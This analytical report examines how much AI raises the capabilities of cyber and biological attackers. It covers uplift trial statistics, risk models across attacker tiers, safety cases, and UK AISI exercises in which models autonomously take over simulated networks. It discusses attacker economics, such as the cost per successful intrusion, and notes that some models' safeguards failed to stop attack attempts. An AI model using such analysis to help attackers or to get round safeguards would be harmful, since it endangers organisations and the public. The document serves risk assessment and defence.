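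People's impressions of their own uplift are no more reliable. In the rice exercise with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants told Anthropic that the task would have been impossible without the model, but they had not tried it without the model. In the laboratory trial, people with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The developers thought they were working faster with AI when it was slowing them down. Expert ratings are useful for finding what a model does well or badly, but they cannot replace a measured baseline.

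Estimates of time saved have a similar weakness. Graders estimated that the strategies from the June rice exercise would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. For the November exercise, the graders' estimate was 15 days, according to Mowshowitz. The tasks differed, so the lower estimate does not mean that Mythos 5.2 was less helpful. Each estimate applies to one task and one group of graders, and should not be used as a general measure of how much a model helps expert teams.

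### The cost of comparing skill levels

Small samples make it hard to measure uplift at all, and comparing uplift between attackers requires much larger ones. Suppose N people take part, half with AI and half without, and individual results have variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread. The estimate of average uplift subtracts one group's average from the other's. Each group has N/2 people, so the variance of the estimate is

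σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

To compare novices with experts, the researchers divide the same people into four equal groups of N/4. They calculate uplift for novices and for experts, then subtract one from the other. Four group averages now contribute uncertainty, so the variance is

4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N.

An estimate of the difference in uplift has four times the variance of an estimate of the average uplift, so its typical error is twice as large. To detect a difference as big as the average uplift, a trial needs four times as many people as it would to detect the average uplift itself. If the difference is half as big, the trial needs 16 times as many, because halving an effect quadruples the required sample.

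Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial around a success rate of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, an uplift of 21.6 percentage points. They calculated that about 150 people would give them a 90% chance of detecting an uplift of that size. Each person could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory.

| Effect to detect | Example | People | Laboratory hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average uplift of 21.6 points | Everyone gains 21.6 | 150 | 23,400 |
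| Difference of 21.6 points | Novices gain 32.4, experts 10.8 | 600 | 93,600 |
| Difference of 10.8 points | Novices gain 27, experts 16.2 | 2,400 | 374,400 |

These are approximations, since the spread of a pass-or-fail result changes with the success rate. If experts are hard to recruit and make up only a tenth of participants, the trial needs nearly three times as many people as it would with equal groups. A stricter significance level would require still more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05.

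If AI helps novices and does nothing for experts, the difference in uplift between the two groups is twice the average uplift, and the original 150 people are enough to detect it. An ordinary trial with two skill levels could therefore reveal extreme differences, even if it missed moderate ones.

By the same arithmetic, a null result for a subgroup means little. Hong and colleagues tested whether prior biology experience changed AI's effect on people's success at growing cells, and found no significant evidence that it did (P = 0.27). But they had admitted only people with very little laboratory experience, so participants' experience varied little. Even the main comparison had less power than planned, because few people completed the core tasks. At the success rate observed without AI, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does not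 show that a novice and a trained biologist would gain equally from AI.

Researchers can make such trials easier to run. Testing the same people with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their participants, removes much of the variation between individuals, although people may learn from one task to the next. Recording how far each person gets provides more information than recording only whether they pass. Written tasks take much less time than laboratory work, so they make a large four-group trial more realistic. A written trial would show how skill affects uplift in planning, but the effect in a laboratory might be different.

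### Should uplift studies test hypotheses?

Romero-Severson and colleagues think this statistical approach is a mistake. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They think a good study should instead record in detail how people use AI, where they make mistakes and how they recover. They add that nobody currently needs uplift studies to give one yes-or-no answer for a regulatory or design decision.

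Detailed observation reveals things that success rates miss. The imaginary red buttons suggest a specific safeguard, such as having models refuse to explain how to operate certain equipment. The chat logs from the larger trial show why AI helped with growing cells and failed with cloning. Such details may be more useful than another ratio with a wide interval to an evaluator who wants to know which part of an attacker's profile limits success.

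But description alone cannot separate the effect of AI from differences between people. With five people in each group, one unusually capable volunteer in the AI group can make AI appear to help when it didn't. The variation that Romero-Severson and colleagues point to is therefore a reason to use larger groups and assign people to them at random. Developers also have to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and some already cite uplift trials in those decisions.

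A study can both describe what happened and estimate the size of an effect. The trial guidelines favour giving such an estimate with an interval. Hong and colleagues reported an estimate of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, alongside chat logs and step-by-step progress. Their estimate is more informative than "not significant" because readers can see that a modest benefit is likely and a large one is not.

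Careful description also requires many participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a study of a very persistent attacker, one with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, should have at least 100 people in the AI group so that it could observe a success that happens about 1% of the time. Even then, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 would succeed. Researchers would need far more people at each level of skill to describe how such rare successes differ between novices and experts.

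## How do risk models combine uplift across attacker tiers?

Researchers have run uplift trials on novices and trained scientists, but nobody can run one on a crime syndicate or a state programme. Researchers instead build risk models for those attackers, estimating how AI changes each factor in expected harm.

### From a benchmark score to yearly harm

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues set out six steps for building such a model. In the companion paper on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues applied them to nine scenarios, including an OC3 group using ransomware against smaller firms:

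1. **Choose a scenario.** It specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Here a group of about ten people with about $1 million attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom.
2. **Split the risk into factors.** There are four: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The steps of the attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
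3. **Estimate the baseline.** From crime data, security companies' reports and expert review, the researchers put the world without AI at 10 groups, 200 attempts each, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to about $102 million a year.
4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** They used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking-contest puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.
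5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts say what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. Then they discuss their answers and revise them.
6. **Simulate.** A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies them. Many thousands of repetitions produce a distribution of yearly harm.

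The distribution can be very wide. For this scenario, with the AI of late 2025, the middle 90% of simulated results run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. The most likely value is about $103 million. It isn't comparable with the baseline, although the two figures look the same, because the peak of such a lopsided distribution is well below its average.

The risk models assume that attackers have full use of the AI system and that defenders do not adapt, so they estimate what the AI's abilities could add under those conditions. They are also dated, because "current" AI in the paper means systems that solved 55% of the Cybench tasks attempted and 12.5% of those on BountyBench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because leading AI models scored about 93%.

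### Nine cyber scenarios

The nine scenarios cover all five of RAND's tiers, although OC1 and OC5 have only one each. The table shows the direction of change with late-2025 AI.

| Tier | Scenario | Expected harm | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Rises most | Rises |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Rises | Does not rise |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Rises | Rises |
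| OC3 | Overloading a firm's online services | Rises | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware, smaller firms | Rises | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware, large firms | Falls | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure | Rises | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure | Rises | Rises |
| OC5 | Espionage | Falls | Falls |

Murray and colleagues also calculate volume uplift, the change in the total number of attempts:

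volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

For ransomware against smaller firms, the most likely values are 12 groups making about 215 attempts each with AI, compared with 10 groups making 200 each without it, which gives a volume uplift of about 1.3. The largest volume uplifts were for OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft. In the data-theft scenario, the chance of success did not rise, so AI either helped those attackers try more often or brought in more of them.

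The increase in harm was large at OC1 but otherwise had no clear relation to the attacker's tier. No single factor explained the increases, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. The pattern might change as models improve. The estimates for large infrastructure assumed that late-2025 AI gave OC4 attackers little help with sophisticated intrusions, but that a model able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks would probably help them.

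The two falls are suspicious, since a capable attacker can ignore a tool that doesn't help. Murray and colleagues think they come partly from the way the ranges were turned into averages. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose an estimator's baseline range for some quantity is 1 to 100, with 10 most likely, which gives an average of 23.5. If the estimator's range with AI is 6 to 24, with 12 most likely, the average drops to 13. AI then appears to reduce the risk, although the estimator thought it would make the typical case worse. The OC5 result is therefore poor evidence that states gain nothing.

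Experts discussing the ransomware scenario suggested that AI might help the weaker OC3 groups but do little for the stronger ones. They also said that the hardest barrier for a newcomer may not be technical. The ransomware gang LockBit asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a chatbot's advice does not provide the money or reputation a newcomer needs.

### Language models in place of experts

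Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller firms. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, or 50 sets of figures per round. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the estimates by simulating five invented specialists. One human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

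Murray and colleagues compared the experts' estimates with the language model's for the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, so the experts' figure for the total increase in harm was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

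This weakens the comparison between tiers. If the language model also underestimates quantities at OC1 and OC2, where much of the gain seems to come from volume, the results understate how much those attackers gain relative to others. But only one OC3 scenario has been checked, so the size of the error at other tiers is unknown. A second human panel on an OC1 or OC4 scenario would be a better use of experts' time than more simulated specialists.

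### Adding up the tiers

Murray and colleagues do not add their nine scenarios together, because each is too narrow for the sum to represent all cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues do produce a total, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, two for each of their tiers AT1 to AT5, and then estimate the harm that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. Anthropic did not release that model to the public, so the case is hypothetical.

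For each kind of attack the calculation is

added harm = q × N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year without AI, q is the number of extra attempts as a fraction of N, P is the success rate of those extra attempts and h is the harm per success. For ransomware against large organisations, in AT3, N is 50,000 and q is 10%, so AI adds 5,000 attempts. Anterola and colleagues take P to be 60%, from the model's results on a practice network. That gives 3,000 extra successes at $4 million each, or $12 billion.

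| Tier | Harm without AI | Harm added by AI | Increase | Share of added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | $120 billion | $26.40 billion | 22% | 39% |
| AT2 | $140 billion | $23.25 billion | 17% | 34% |
| AT3 | $150 billion | $18.00 billion | 12% | 27% |
| AT4 | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| AT5 | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.90 billion | 14% | 100% |

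AT1 and AT2 together account for $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion total, or 73%, and AT4 and AT5 for only about $0.25 billion. Most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and common malware, but a reader who saw only the total might attribute it to elite hackers bringing down power grids.

The total also depends less on the particular model than it seems to, because only the AT3 rows use a test of what the model can do. The total is still about $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which did worse on the practice network, and $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the exercise. Nearly three-quarters of the figure for Mythos Preview therefore does not depend on its score.

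### Who can get access

The release condition (how people can access a model) affects some attackers much more than others. Anterola and colleagues multiply each tier's added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for an open public service. The factor combines whether an attacker can get an account, how much of the model's ability remains, how fast the attacker can use it and how often misuse goes undetected, plus an allowance for leaks.

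| Tier | Exposure, open weights | Exposure, public service with filters | Exposure, vetted users | Added harm, public | Added harm, vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.001 | $26,400 million | $26 million |
| AT2 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.005 | $23,250 million | $116 million |
| AT3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.009 | $18,000 million | $162 million |
| AT4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.045 | $238 million | $11 million |
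| AT5 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.090 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Total | | | | $67,900 million | $316 million |

Vetting keeps out nearly all AT1 attackers because few could pass an identity check. A state can get access through a front company, a stolen account or an insider, so its exposure factor is 90 times as high. As a result, AT1 attackers cause the most added harm when the service is public, while AT3 attackers cause about half of the added harm when only vetted users have access. If a developer moved from public to vetted access but kept testing its model with novices, it would be measuring uplift for attackers who mostly no longer had access.

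The other exposure factors are less convincing. Open weights double the harm at every tier, although a state with good models of its own might gain little from another one and a gang that no provider would accept as a customer might gain a lot. Filters protect slightly better against AT5 than AT1, which is hard to reconcile with the point that sophisticated attackers are harder to stop. All the factors are the researchers' own assumptions, which they describe as targets for auditors to check.

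### Attackers who are already active

The calculation counts only extra attempts and leaves out any improvement in the attempts that people would have made anyway. Anterola and colleagues also give a more general formula that would include both, because it subtracts all the harm without AI from all the harm with it.

For ransomware against large organisations, the success rate without AI is 50%. Suppose that established gangs use the model too, and that their success rate rises to the same 60% as for the extra attempts:

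- **With AI:** 55,000 attempts × 60% × $4 million = $132 billion
- **Without AI:** 50,000 attempts × 50% × $4 million = $100 billion

The added harm is $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The lower figure leaves out $20 billion from uplift to attackers who were already active, which most people would expect an uplift figure for AT3 to measure.

The same change can be made throughout AT1 to AT3. In AT4 and AT5, the success rates for extra attempts describe newcomers who mostly fail, so they can't be used for established elite teams. For those teams, the table below instead uses an illustrative increase of one percentage point in success rates from AI.

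| Tier | Extra attempts only | With gains to active attackers | With gains to active attackers, vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | $26.40 billion | $50.40 billion | $0.05 billion |
| AT2 | $23.25 billion | $65.75 billion | $0.33 billion |
| AT3 | $18.00 billion | $48.00 billion | $0.43 billion |
| AT4 | $0.24 billion | $4.99 billion | $0.22 billion |
| AT5 | $0.01 billion | $3.01 billion | $0.27 billion |
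| Total | $67.90 billion | $172.15 billion | $1.31 billion |

AT2 overtakes AT1 as the largest source of added harm. A single percentage point also multiplies the contribution of AT4 and AT5 by more than 30, because each success at those tiers does so much damage. Under vetted access, their share of the added harm rises from under 4% to almost 40%.

This could change a decision, because Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with $1 billion a year, a rough reference point taken from a California law on catastrophic AI risks. Their figure for vetted access, $0.32 billion, is below that point, but $1.31 billion is above it. The AT5 figure in the original calculation is tiny mainly because the calculation leaves out established elite attackers, so it is not evidence that AI gives them little help.

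### How firm are the inputs?

Anterola and colleagues state that the numbers in their calculation are their own starting assumptions. They chose the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, so the large share assigned to AT1 and AT2 is a modelling choice, not a finding. The $500 billion has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every other dollar figure moves in proportion to it.

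They also have two estimates of the AT3 success rate. The practice network gives 60%, and multiplying the success rates of the separate steps of an attack gives 8.4%. With the lower rate, AT3 would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion, and the total would be about $52.4 billion.

Anterola and colleagues treat the two rates as estimates of the same thing and leave the gap between them unresolved. Part of the gap may be the effect of AI, because the step-by-step rates, borrowed from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, match that scenario's baseline without AI. But the 8.4% would then conflict with the 50% that Anterola and colleagues use for AT3 attacks without AI. Some of the gap may also come from what counts as an attempt. If most attempts fail at the first step, counting only attempts where the intruder is already inside will give a much higher success rate.

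The calculation also ignores defenders' use of AI, which may be most effective against phishing and common malware. If defensive AI cancelled half the added harm from AT1 and AT2, the total would drop to $43.1 billion and AT3's share would rise to about 42%. Adding up the tiers separately also misses the effects of trade between attackers. A low-tier thief may sell passwords to a ransomware gang, so keeping the thief away from a model could also reduce harm at AT3.

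Anterola and colleagues are most confident that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm a year. This holds across the whole interval for the $500 billion baseline, and also when defenders cancel all the added harm from AT1 and AT2. It fails if defenders cancel that harm, the baseline is only $100 billion and the AT3 success rate is 8.4%, because the added harm is then about $0.55 billion. These assumptions all lower the estimate of the model's effect, and the combination is probably unlikely. The conclusion is reasonable, but the split between tiers is much less secure.

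### Why biology has no total

For biology, Anterola and colleagues also multiply attempts, chance of success and harm, but they measure harm in casualties instead of dollars and don't assign values to the terms. Researchers can use breach reports to correct a misjudged cyberattack rate, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate for a whole attack, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but there is no record to test them against.

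Anterola and colleagues want an expert exercise that estimates each stage of an attack separately, covers all the stages, states its baseline and is trusted by several companies. They found no published exercise that meets all four criteria. They recommend making separate estimates for each attacker tier, because a team skilled enough for one laboratory stage is more likely to manage the next.

They sketch a rule for developers to use once such estimates exist. A developer would add safeguards if AI multiplied the chance of success by an agreed number, such as two, and the gain came from the stages that now hold attackers back. Better ideas alone would not trigger safeguards. Requiring progress at the hard stages is sensible, but a ratio is an unreliable trigger when the chance of success without AI is so close to zero.

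### A model of lone attackers

GovAI modeled one kind of biological attacker, estimating the risk that an individual or very small group would start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimate assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps attackers write satisfactory plans. It also assumes that no safeguards are in place.

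GovAI divides potential attackers into three types. These are its central estimates, with the share who would try given per million people per year.

| Type of person | Number | Able to make a virus, without AI | Able to make a virus, with AI | Would try, without AI | Would try, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
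| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Multiplying across a row gives the expected number of capable people who try each year, before subtracting those stopped by police or others. With AI, this number doubles for biologists with doctorates, from 0.009 to 0.018. For graduates it rises 22 times, from 0.006 to 0.132, because 11 times as many are able and the share of those who are willing doubles. Biologists with doctorates make up just over half of these attackers without AI and about a tenth with it.

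GovAI estimates the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without AI (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% with it (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The agreement is encouraging, but the reviewers had seen GovAI's figures and may have stayed close to them.

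Whether AI already meets GovAI's condition is a separate question. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no benefit from mid-2025 models on the core tasks, but the upper end of its interval is a gain of nearly 11 percentage points, so it does not quite rule out a gain of 10 even for those older models.

### A safety case for novices only

A developer can also use a model of one attacker to argue that a release is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant whose safeguards must keep novices from misusing it. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

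The uplift model measures effort in time. A curve gives a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work, and a separate estimate describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. Testers then try to get around the safeguards, and the time they need shows how much extra work the safeguards create. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

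Suppose that each month of work with the assistant adds one percentage point to the chance of success, and that getting around the safeguards takes a month. A novice who gives up after three months has two months left, so the chance of success falls from 3% to 2%. For a team prepared to spend three years, it falls from 36% to 35%. The safeguards remove a third of the novice's chance and less than a thirtieth of the team's. Evidence that a delay deters novices is therefore of little use in predicting how it affects patient attackers.

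Limiting the case to novices makes it much easier to test, because the testers must be at least as capable as the attackers they represent. A developer can hire people more skilled than a novice, but not a team that is reliably better than a state's.

The definition also makes it harder to borrow figures from other models. Clymer and colleagues treat "novice" and "lone wolf" as the same thing, but GovAI's lone wolves include 150,000 biologists with doctorates. A developer that used GovAI's baseline in this safety case would include people the case excludes by definition.

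The argument depends on the claim that the assistant adds risk only by helping novices, and only along the route to harm that the developer has modelled. The developer has to support that claim with separate evidence about skilled and well-funded attackers. The claim would have been hard to support for Claude Mythos 5, since Anthropic thought the model could probably help expert teams. A case of this kind would not have covered those teams, however well the model's safeguards stopped novices.

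## Do attacker tiers still hold when AI supplies skill and labour?

The usual scales rank attackers largely by how much they know and how many people they have. AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only advising on them, now supply both knowledge and labour. A lone amateur who uses an agent may manage what used to take a trained team, and the label "OC1" would then understate the danger. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that traditional assumptions about the relationship between an attacker's sophistication and an attack's complexity "no longer hold".

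They rely mainly on cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to run an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000. For comparison, SaferAI's risk model assumes that an OC3 ransomware group of about ten people, without AI, succeeds roughly 13 times a year. The counts aren't equivalent, since an organisation that received a demand may not have paid, but one person was still working at something like the scale of a ten-person group.

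The other case was an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A group like this probably had the skill already, so AI saved it labour. With people doing only 10 to 20% of that work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, if tactical work was what limited them.

Neither case has a baseline, since nobody knows what the extortionist would have achieved without AI, and the state group might have run the same campaign with more staff. Anthropic could report only the attackers it detected, so the cases don't show how often an amateur with an agent fails.

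### Before AI and with it

An attacker's profile before AI is one thing, and what the attacker can do with AI is another. Conditional uplift is the map between them. To say that an amateur with AI "acts like OC3" is to make a claim about two points on that map:

P(success | AI, OC1) ≈ P(success | no AI, OC3).

Suppose that a model working alone can take over a certain network 60% of the time (an invented figure) once it is inside, and that stronger attackers can improve on this rate.

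| Starting tier | Takeover once inside, without AI | Takeover once inside, with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1% | 60% | 59 points |
| OC2 | 15% | 62% | 47 points |
| OC3 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| OC4 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

The amateur with AI now does better than an OC3 group without it. The gap between OC1 and OC4 has shrunk from 89 points to 35, so the tier has become a worse guide to what an attacker can do. But uplift still differs twelvefold between OC1 and OC4. If the model succeeded every time for every attacker, uplift would be 100% minus the attacker's chance of success without AI, so it would depend entirely on the starting tier even though the tier no longer affected the outcome.

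The objection is therefore right that an attacker's tier doesn't predict what they can do with AI. Tiers can still serve as starting points for measuring uplift, but an analyst has to measure the attacker's ability with AI rather than infer it from the tier.

### Attacks on practice networks

The best measurements of that other end come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In its exercise The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a simulated corporate network and has to take it over in 32 steps without human help. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

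| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

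The figures up to April are mostly from Anterola and colleagues. GPT-4o's average is for a budget of 10 million tokens, and the others are for 100 million. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 and its average of 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the 6 in 10, which is for a newer version of the same model, and gives GPT-5.5 a score of 3 in 10 instead of 2. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other exercise at the time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

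Anterola and colleagues point out that 2 successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the ranking of the April models is uncertain. The change from no completions in 45 attempts to several in every ten is much clearer.

Other models soon completed the exercise too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that four publicly released closed models had done so, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights within days. It fully completed the exercise about three months after the first closed models did, though less reliably. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

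The Last Ones has no active defenders and contains a planted route to the goal. AISI's harder exercise, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In results published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

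AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

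Since nobody helped the models, these scores are roughly what a person with no hacking skill could expect from the same starting point, given the same model, software and budget. They are less informative about skilled attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, although AISI said that a person steering the agent might improve the results. On Zero Energy, a skilled user could hardly raise GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate and could only save time and money. Any larger gain for experts would have to appear on harder targets.

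### Computing budget in place of staff

AI weakens the link between money and headcount that RAND's single rank relies on. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. RAND's ceiling for OC1, the lowest tier, is one person with $1,000 and a few days. That would cover five median runs, so this attack falls within OC1 by resources.

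The cost of using AI on The Last Ones can be roughly compared with wages. At the yearly cost per person that RAND's tiers imply, 20 hours of an expert's time would cost between $500 and $3,300. The exercise's full allowance of 100 million tokens would cost about $230 at the per-token rate of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. Failed attempts raise the cost of each success, but a model that succeeded half the time would still cost about $460 per success, at or below the bottom of the human range.

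More computing also makes each attempt more likely to succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on tests with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about five points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens.

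How much this pattern matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone with one difficult target gets less and less for each extra dollar, but someone who would accept any of thousands of targets can spend the money on more attempts. A simpler measure for the second attacker is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that this cost is an important barrier for non-state attackers with limited resources and many possible targets. At $168 a run, an OC3 budget of $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs, far more than ten people could carry out by hand in the months RAND allows them.

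Those prices are for models without the public versions' safeguards, and an OC1 attacker can't simply buy one. The attacker would have to get round the safeguards, which takes skill or patience, or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Haigh expects such models during 2027, because AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight releases trail the best closed ones by four to six months. Until then, differences between attackers may depend more on access to a capable model without safeguards than on hacking skill.

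### Agents and biological tools

Much of the specialised software that biologists use to predict how proteins behave or to design new ones is free. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading AI-enabled tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The expertise needed to run these tools keeps most people from misusing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that AI could therefore lower barriers just by helping people use existing tools, without advancing biology at all.

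RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether agents built on seven leading models can do this. Many scored around 80% when they had to name a suitable tool for a stated function, but all did worse when the question was set in a realistic design scenario. The agents also had to operate two tools on small test problems. They often succeeded, but most could not do so consistently, and many failures came from mishandled data or errors in working unaided.

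The researchers also varied how much biological detail the instructions contained, to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail helped on some problems and made no reliable difference on others. On one problem, many models did worse with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that even someone with deep knowledge may struggle to predict what information an agent needs.

An expert's instructions were often no better than a beginner's, which seems to support the objection. But a longer prompt is a weak substitute for an expert, because a biologist watching the agent could notice and correct a mishandled file or an implausible result. Lee and colleagues think the extra information failed on that one problem because it didn't address the agents' mistakes.

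The study therefore does not show how much expertise still matters once a person can intervene. It also covers only the first steps of design on a computer. Closed models often refused the riskier tasks, so a user's choice of model may have mattered as much as their knowledge of biology.

### What AI does not supply

AISI's exercises started with the attacker inside the network, but a real attacker has to get in first. We add that step for the invented attackers above and assume that AI doesn't help with it.

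| Starting tier | Gets inside | Whole attack, without AI | Whole attack, with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 2% | 0.02% | 1.2% | 1.2 points |
| OC2 | 10% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 4.7 points |
| OC3 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| OC4 | 80% | 72% | 76% | 4 points |

Once inside, the amateur with AI outperformed an unaided OC3 group, but over the whole attack the amateur is still slightly behind an unaided OC2 hacker. The largest uplift has moved from OC1 to OC3, which has enough access to use the model's help and still has room to improve.

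The assumption that AI doesn't help with access is already doubtful, though, because the agent in the extortion case broke into company networks itself. AISI plans a version of Zero Energy that starts from outside, which should better show how far the first table applies to a complete attack. An insider's position, a state's legal cover and the trust of other criminals are harder for an agent to provide. It is also unknown whether an agent can evade a competent security team, because no such team took part in these tests.

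AI is less able to make up for an attacker's missing resources in biology. A model can't provide restricted materials or a laboratory, and novices in the largest laboratory trial mostly failed even when they were given equipment and materials. A RAND report described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* proposes disrupting access to materials as a layer of defence separate from restricting information. Such controls still work when an attacker has excellent advice.

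Hands-on skill is a less certain barrier than materials. Chan and colleagues describe experiments where a model's scripts directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly, and a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. If this becomes routine, someone with an automated laboratory will need much less hands-on skill, but people without the robots would still need it. A profile would then have to give more weight to facilities and less to training.

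As AI makes knowledge more equal, materials, facilities and access to targets therefore matter more for ranking attackers by danger. In biology they may already matter most. The argument is weaker in cyber, because agents may learn to get their own access and attackers can buy much of the rest. In both fields, the attacker's profile still has to include skill as part of the baseline.

### Who gains the most?

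The second table is relevant to the view that AI gives the largest absolute gains to people who are already capable. Chan and colleagues lean towards this view for biology, partly because organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on information. The espionage case is also consistent with this view. A state that could run several times as many operations with the same staff would gain more than any amateur, even if each operation's chance of success hardly changed.

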